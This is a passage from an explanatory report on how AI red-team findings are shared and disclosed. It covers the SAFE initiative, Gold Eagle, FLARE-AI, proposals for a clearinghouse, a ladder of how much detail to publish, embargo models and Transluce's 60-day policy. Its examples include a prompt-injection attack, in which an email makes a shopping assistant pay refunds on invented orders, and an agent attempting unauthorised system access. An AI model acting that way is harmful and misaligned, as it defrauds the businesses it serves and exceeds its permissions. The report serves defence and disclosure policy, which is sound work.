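Under the proposed SAFE initiative, an organisation would report an incident in confidence. Analysts would look for its causes in the model, the tools, the monitoring and the people involved, notify anyone affected, and look for failures that recur across member organisations. They might then publish tests or recommended settings that others could reuse. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the draft principles, under which no single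 company could control the findings and the purpose would be to learn, not to assign blame.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part. If an AI agent tries and fails to enter a system it isn't authorised to use, nobody outside the company normally hears about it. Krell also argues that ordinary disclosure doesn't suit such cases, because there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability to assign a number to. His argument qualifies the workshop's optimism in 2022. CERT/CC's contacts and practices would carry over to a shared jailbreak, but they suit an agent's bad judgement less well, because it looks more like a pilot's error than a broken part.

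Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined SAFE by early August. Without them, SAFE could warn the businesses that use their models but would have no agreed way of getting the models repaired. It would also depend on what those companies chose to reveal, as Hugging Face did when, after the attack on its systems, it had to ask OpenAI for the records. SAFE's strength is that its more than 120 members include banks, security firms and other companies that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out.

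### What the US government has planned

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. American banks have used a similar centre since 1999 to warn one another about attacks. The AI centre was meant to pass threat information to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. That would fill a gap, because these operators use AI models but are not part of the developers' private channel.

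On 14 July 2026 the government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that gathers software flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. It is clearly needed, because AI models now find such flaws in great numbers. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the clearinghouse's task as identifying and repairing software vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen would fit that description much less well than a hospital's outdated login page.

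Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

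In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) described a White House AI task force that did not include CISA, which takes part in Gold Eagle and has long worked with infrastructure operators. Experts thought the task force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. A warning system needs people whom a water company already knows and trusts, and those relationships take years to build.

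### FLARE-AI and its one form

FLARE-AI, which came out in summer 2026, is meant to connect the existing channels without replacing them. Its designers first examined 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE and several databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers among them tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

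The designers identified five problems:

- **Finding the right form.** Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.
- **Knowing what it covers.** Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, for example, but its reward programme accepts only three.
- **Giving the right details.** Developers need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used a website, a direct connection or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave a blank box.
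- **Passing reports on.** Organisations use incompatible categories and seldom forward reports, so a researcher has to fill in a separate form for each one.
- **Handling illegal evidence.** Sexual images of children can be illegal even to possess, so a researcher who attaches one as proof may commit a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

The number of compulsory fields ranged from 4 on one of OpenAI's forms to as many as 20 on CISA's. MITRE's form had 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. Only Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database allowed anonymous reports. Nine systems offered a route to public disclosure.

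Eight of the 12 had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with others. Three of those eight belong to developers, whose forms accept only reports of flaws in their own products. Having a coordination policy does not guarantee that a developer will share findings with competitors.

The shop's testers could report the flaw through FLARE-AI. They would first answer three questions: whether anyone has already suffered harm, whether a person with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If they answered yes to the third, the site would stop the report and direct them to the proper authorities. They would answer yes only to the second, so the site would treat the flaw as a vulnerability and show only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory, and the full version has up to 30.

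When the testers name the three affected models, the FLARE-AI site suggests sending the report to the three developers, CERT/CC and suitable databases. The testers choose the recipients, and the site sends each one the same machine-readable report. The testers can also download the report and send it themselves. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

The link to CERT/CC is probably the most useful part. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts and its parent institute's AI team will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where a report justifies it, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, suppliers and companies that build the models into products. They can also give the flaw a public identifier. They may reach a fourth developer, or the shop's software supplier, even if the testers hadn't thought of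 either.

FLARE-AI can deliver a report but can't make anyone act on it. It reaches some developers through an official email address, where a researcher may get the same automated reply that Barton-Cooper received from SpaceXAI. An NDA may also forbid a researcher to send the report to more than one company. FLARE-AI also makes bad reports easier to send, so one AI-generated report of an imaginary flaw could waste experts' time at 20 organisations at once.

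Longpre and colleagues say they have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European, so the system may work less well for flaws in Chinese models, which many businesses download and run themselves.

### A clearinghouse that owns the problem

With FLARE-AI, the person who found the flaw still decides whom to tell. Several researchers would give that decision to a clearinghouse, a neutral body that receives findings, grades them and passes them to everyone affected. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone in the supply chain, from the companies that provide training data to the websites that host models.

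Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version is more detailed. Their clearinghouse would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade them on a common severity scale. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. In the 2025 case, X would have had the same 50 days as OpenAI. Once developers had been given time to make repairs, the clearinghouse would pay the researcher a bounty and help them publish. It would also publish statistics on how often each model failed, how badly, and how long its developer took to fix the failures.

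The participating developers would fund the bounties, which is fair because they benefit. But a developer with embarrassing statistics could threaten to leave. Also, if each company paid for the flaws found in its own models, it would save money whenever the clearinghouse found fewer. A fee based on revenue would avoid that problem, and a legal duty to pay it would remove the threat to leave.

The clearinghouse would have little formal power under this proposal. CERT/CC pressures slow companies mainly by publishing flaws they haven't fixed. That works less well for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, because publishing the method would endanger the public. But a clearinghouse could still announce that a named company had left a severe flaw open for 90 days, without saying how the attack worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could also give governments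 a basis for compulsory repair deadlines. Those deadlines would need to allow for temporary measures, since developers often can't remove the underlying weakness.

Most flaws may not need a new institution. CERT/CC already has the contacts, the procedures and a connection to FLARE-AI. With more staff and steadier funding, it could handle ordinary jailbreaks. But jailbreaks that help people make weapons take rare expertise to judge and much stricter security to store.

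### One store of working attacks

An effective clearinghouse would hold attacks that still work against every important model, and criminals and hostile states would want them. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had got into its private list of security flaws. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of them against Firefox users.

Suppose 500 organisations each hold a different unfixed jailbreak, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in this year. On average, thieves would get five jailbreaks. If a single clearinghouse held all 500 and had the same 1% chance, the average would still be five, but a successful thief would get all 500. A break-in would probably also be more likely, because more people would try.

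Sharing findings without a clearinghouse also carries a risk of leaks. If a researcher sends a jailbreak to 20 organisations and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. If only three developers were affected, a clearinghouse that told just those three would leave far fewer copies in circulation. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a central store, and FLARE-AI avoids having one, but every recipient still has to protect its own copy.

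The clearinghouse's staff could keep a list of affected models, severity grades and deadlines separately from the working prompts, which researchers would encrypt so that only the affected developers could read them. This would protect most of the collection, though the staff would still need to see an attack to grade it.

It would conflict with another of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's ideas, that the clearinghouse host shared collections of jailbreaks for developers to train their filters on. For the most dangerous attacks, developers could instead send their filters to the clearinghouse, which would test them on its own isolated machines and return only the scores. A developer learns less from a score than from the attack itself, so the clearinghouse should save this method for jailbreaks that could help someone kill a great many people. Developers could exchange the others much more freely.

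## How much can be published without giving attackers a method?

A researcher who has told every affected developer about a flaw still has to decide how much to tell everyone else. In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues treated openness as a scale. At the low end, a team only vaguely describes what it has achieved. Further up, it publishes pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), and at the top it releases the source code, trained models and tutorials. The more the team releases, the less skill and computing power others need to repeat the result, whether they are students or criminals.

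Brundage and colleagues meant their scale for new AI capabilities, but it also suits red-team findings. Computer security researchers often publish a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible, and hold back the fully working version.

### A ladder of detail

Suppose the attack on the furniture shop's assistant hides an instruction in a customer's email. The testers could describe the finding at seven levels of detail, starting with the least revealing.

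| Level of detail | What the testers would publish | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some shopping assistants pay refunds on invented orders | The public and regulators |
| Affected systems | The names and versions of the three models with the flaw | Businesses that use those models |
| Severity | The attack works in 3% of attempts, at up to £200 each | Anyone deciding how quickly to act |
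| Type of weakness | The assistant obeys instructions in emails it reads | Red teams at other developers |
| Working defence | Check every refund against the order records before paying | Businesses that run assistants |
| Redacted example | A record of one attack without the wording that made it work | Outside reviewers, and staff searching old logs for fraud |
| Full method | The exact emails, settings and number of attempts | The three developers, who have to reproduce the flaw and test a repair |

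Most people don't need the full method to protect themselves. A company can act the same day if it knows which models have the flaw, how serious it is and what stops it. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a coordinator could route reports by subscription, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3. The same system could control the level of detail, sending Meta the full method and a company that uses Llama only the severity and the defence.

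*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of Bostrom's types (defined in *types of information hazards*) correspond to levels of the ladder. A working prompt is a data hazard, because the danger lies in the specific content. The type of weakness is an idea hazard, because a general idea can be dangerous without the details. Announcing that a flaw exists can be an attention hazard if it makes attackers look somewhere they had ignored. For jailbreaks this danger is usually small, because attackers already assume they can break any model with enough effort.

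Describing a defence can also help attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. The Grover articles that got past the researchers' detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could use it to pick out such articles. The shop can safely tell others to check refunds against order records, because knowing about the check doesn't help anyone pass it, but a developer should be much more careful about publishing a copy of its filter.

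Publishing a general description of an attack without the full method is probably less safe than it was in 2018. Filling in the gaps used to take skill, but an attacker can now ask an AI model to write and test hundreds of versions. Before publishing a description, researchers could give it to a colleague who hasn't seen the attack and see how long the colleague takes to reconstruct it with the help of a capable model. If it takes only an afternoon, the description would help attackers nearly as much as the full method.

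### What a deadline does

Suppose a flaw causes one unit of harm a day while few attackers know about it, and five units a day once the full method is public. Without outside pressure, the developer fixes it after 120 days. If somebody publishes the method immediately, the developer puts other work aside and fixes it in 15 days. If a researcher warns the developer privately and promises to publish after 60 days, the developer fixes it on day 45.

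| What the researcher does | Harm per day | Days of harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the flaw secret | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Publishes the full method at once | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Sets a 60-day embargo | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Keeps it secret for a year, if no fix exists | 1 | 365 | 365 |
| Publishes it for a year, if no fix exists | 5 | 365 | 1,825 |

The embargo does best because it puts pressure on the developer without helping attackers. Immediate publication beats secrecy only because it makes the developer eight times as fast while making the daily harm only five times as great. If publicity multiplied the daily harm by ten, the total harm from immediate publication would be 150, which is worse than secrecy. If publicity only doubled the daily harm, perhaps because most attackers already knew the method, the total would be 30, which is better than even the embargo.

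The result also depends on whether the developer meets the deadline. If it fixes the flaw 15 days after publication, the total is 60 during the embargo plus 75 afterwards, or 135, which is worse than secrecy. On these figures, the embargo is better than immediate publication if the developer has more than a two-thirds chance of fixing the flaw by day 45, and better than secrecy if the chance is more than one in six. If researchers extended the deadline whenever a developer missed it, developers would learn to ignore deadlines.

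By these figures, a 15-day deadline looks even better, since a developer that can fix a public flaw in 15 days can presumably fix a private one as quickly. But the figures don't measure whether rushing makes the fix worse. The filter that Anthropic added to return Claude Fable 5 to the market blocked harmless requests more often, and a developer with more time might build a more precise one.

When no fix exists, publicity can't speed one up, so publishing the method only adds attackers. The researcher can still publish a warning with a partial defence, without the method. If that helped businesses protect themselves, it could bring the harm below one unit a day.

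### What happened with software flaws

Arora, Telang and Xu studied disclosure deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public body chooses how long to wait before disclosing a flaw, and the software company decides when to release a patch. The company typically releases it later than is best for society, so the public body does best to shorten the wait. They also found that a longer wait doesn't always produce a better patch, which weakens one of the main arguments for long embargoes.

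They then added workarounds, steps that users can take before a patch arrives, such as lowering a refund limit. Workarounds give the public body more leverage, so it can set an earlier deadline. But they can also increase total harm, because some users can't apply them. A large retailer with its own engineers can act on an early warning, but a small shop that bought its assistant ready-made may be left exposed.

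Real companies release patches sooner when flaws are made public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used data from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, the coordination centre that handled the 2025 jailbreaks. It found that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. A later version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

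That is a large effect, but much smaller than the one in the example. If publicity made the developer two and a half times as fast, the average wait would fall from 120 days to 48. At five units a day, immediate publication would then result in 240 units, twice as many as secrecy. The research therefore supports private warnings with a deadline better than immediate publication. It is also fairly old, and it concerns companies that could usually write a patch once they decided to.

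How much to publish also depends on how easily attackers can find flaws themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a software company that discloses a flaw by releasing the update that repairs it. Users then decide whether the update is worth the trouble of installing. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when a hacker could easily search for an unknown flaw. AI models have made that search much easier, so keeping an ordinary software flaw secret now protects people less than it used to.

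### Where AI differs from software

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the rules of computer security may not work for AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because engineers can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. A software update can't change people's habit of recognising one another by voice.

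They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only the effects on security, not the other benefits of open science, so a researcher could accept their conclusion and still decide to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a published method but not to discover it. A hostile state with its own AI researchers may gain little from a paper, and someone who can't follow the instructions gains nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Such a group may well be in this zone, able to copy a jailbreak from a paper but not to invent a new one for a well-defended model.

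People who favour publication often argue that somebody else will find the method anyway. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers who could find a method themselves gain less from its publication. But they object to judging the risk by the most capable attackers alone. They also think researchers should ignore the chance that another team will publish soon, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

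Their argument mainly concerns research that creates new tools for misuse. A flaw in a model on a developer's own servers is more like a software bug, because one change can protect every user at once. But that change rarely removes the weakness entirely. Suppose the fix stops 90% of the harm, and variants of the attack cause the rest. Over a year, an embargo followed by publication of the full method would cause 45 units of harm before the fix and 160 after it, or 205 in total. Keeping everything secret would cause about 145. An embargo followed by a general account that gave attackers no help would cause 77. A researcher should therefore not treat a fix as permission to publish everything, although the general account works this well only if the developer still hurries to fix the flaw because they expect the account to be published.

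### Models that nobody can recall

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so its developer can release a safer version but can't remove the old one from other people's machines. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths were furious. The researcher wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys, and each building's owner would have had to pay for new locks.

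For an open-weight model, how much detail to publish depends on who is at risk. An instruction hidden in an email harms the business that runs the model, and the business can defend itself with a check on refunds or a filter. Nobody has a complete list of the businesses that downloaded the model, so a private warning won't reach them all. The researcher should publicly name the affected versions and a defence that works, but hold back the exact emails because many businesses will be slow to act.

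A jailbreak is different because the person running the model may be the attacker, who will not install a filter. Publishing the jailbreak therefore does little for defence, and a 60-day delay doesn't help if no fix will be ready by then. Skilled attackers wouldn't gain much either, since they can retrain an open model to stop refusing. Publication would most help people who can copy a prompt but don't know how to retrain a model. If the jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the researcher should withhold the full method permanently. A jailbreak written for an old open model may also work on a new closed one, so publishing it isn't necessarily harmless.

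### Transluce's 60-day norm

Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, published a disclosure policy on 27 August 2026 that turns many of these considerations into rules. The policy divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is a flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do real harm, and that has a specific, feasible fix. These include ordinary hacking flaws and the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Most other problems, including flattery, deception, hate speech and manipulation, count as behavioural flaws.

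Transluce generally warns the developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days to publish, unless both sides agree on a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. That limit is longer than the 30 or 45 days Anthropic allows when it reports flaws in other organisations' software, and the 17 to 50 days companies had before CERT/CC published the 2025 jailbreaks. If the vulnerability may affect other systems, Transluce may also send details to their developers and to companies that host the models.

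It has no standard waiting period for behavioural flaws. Timing depends on whether a repair is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. This is sensible because an attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, but a worried parent could switch to another product the same day.

Transluce allows itself five exceptions:

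- **Information hazards.** It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as how to produce dangerous biological material, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the model. It mentions open-weight models specifically.
- **Integrity of tests.** It may keep back some attacks so that it can check whether a developer has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples.
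- **Uncooperative developers.** It may give no advance notice to a developer that doesn't offer researchers a safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against them.
- **Binding agreements.** An NDA or other contract may prevent it from following the policy.
- **Privacy.** It may remove sensitive personal information.

The classes don't quite fit the hardest cases. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific repair, and a universal jailbreak may not have one. Read strictly, the policy would then treat the jailbreak as a behavioural flaw, with no 60-day norm. Transluce would probably still warn the developer and withhold the method as an information hazard, but it would be better if the policy stated how to handle a severe flaw that nobody can fix.

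The exception for uncooperative developers puts pressure on companies that threaten researchers, but it could harm those companies' users. Sending the warning through CERT/CC would protect the researcher without leaving those users exposed. The exception for contracts may matter most in practice, because the evaluators with the best access have usually signed a contract, as Transluce has with OpenAI.

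### What researchers have chosen to publish

Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on its own models with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which is publication at the most detailed level of the ladder. The attackers were 324 American crowdworkers, who talked to a chatbot and tried to make it say obnoxious or harmful things. After each message they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end of each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

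Ganguli and colleagues hoped other researchers would use the data to learn what successful attacks look like, automate red-teaming and build filters that detect harmful text. They also described their methods at length, because they had often been unsure how to proceed even after reading earlier research. They wanted the field to develop shared standards.

The release seems reasonable for its time. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice, and the models were far less capable than today's. Developers can also train filters on thousands of old attacks, even if they no longer work. The same decision would be harder to justify for a current model that could help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic now runs its biology bounty with far more secrecy.

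Academic researchers commonly warn the companies first and then publish a good deal. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, 90 days later. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a tool that attacks language models automatically and acknowledges that people could misuse it. The researchers reported every vulnerability they found to the relevant companies before publication. The ethics statement gives no waiting period, and the paper includes code for one successful attack.

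A team can truthfully say it warned a company about a flaw before publishing, even if it gave only one day's notice. Research papers should therefore include the dates of the warning and publication, and whether the attack still worked at publication. Readers could then judge whether the company had a realistic chance to respond.

### A warning without a method

The biggest recent decision to withhold a method concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much detail to publish, as researchers do when they find a jailbreak. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose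 and when.

In terms of the ladder, they disclosed that the weaknesses exist, lie in the underlying mathematics, and pose no immediate threat to the public. As a defence, they recommended moving to newer "post-quantum" standards that rest on different mathematics. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. The weak cryptography at issue in December, however, was already protecting the internet, and replacing it would take time. Anthropic and OpenAI don't plan to finish moving their own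 systems off it until the first half of 2027.

The lack of detail made it hard even for security experts to tell how serious the problem was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing warnings. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, yet it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies soared.

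In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reported that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries merely weakened the mathematics or broke it completely. People filled this "information vacuum" with increasingly dire speculation, and some feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

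Withholding the method was still probably right, because attackers could have used it long before most organisations had replaced their systems. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge. Naming them would help organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also show a hostile state which ones to target with its own models. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so others may well find them soon. Secrecy helps only if defenders use the extra time to replace their systems.

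The order of events caused some of the confusion. The companies' reassurance came three days after the government's warning. Earlier that week, Anthropic had also announced an unrelated weakness in the kind of cryptography that people were supposed to adopt. A single statement on Wednesday explaining the urgency, the defence and the difference between the two discoveries could have prevented much of the speculation without revealing anything more to attackers.

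### The case against withholding

When a company withholds its method, outsiders can't check its claim. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that of the two results in July, the attack on HAWK was much easier to check than the AES result. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could confirm that it recovered secret keys. A computer-checked proof can help with results like the AES one, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem it proves means what the researchers say it means.

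A company could let independent experts repeat a dangerous result in a secure room and publish their names and conclusions. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of its full report, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the attack, but once the company released the report, anyone could use it to confirm that the text hadn't changed. The company would still need the experts, because the fingerprint wouldn't prove that the findings were correct.

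Defenders may also need more detail than a developer wants to give. The furniture shop can't search last month's emails for signs of fraud if it knows only that a flaw exists, but a redacted example might be enough. A company that sells filters may need hundreds of complete attacks to train a filter, and a developer could supply these under contract without posting them online.

Secrecy can also hide neglect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this objection to developers' NDAs, and would let researchers publish a general account of a flaw after a fix or a set period. If the company was slow to act, that account would reveal more about the company than about the flaw. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that companies might cite misuse to protect a commercial advantage, and asked anyone who withholds research to state the reasons publicly.

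Withholding everything can lead to the leak it was meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some dissatisfied researchers publish vulnerabilities anyway, for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. They cite an independent researcher who recently published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break their promises to researchers. A developer can reduce this danger by agreeing on a publication date at the start. It should also publish the dates when it received the report and fixed the flaw. These show whether it acted promptly and don't reveal the attack method.
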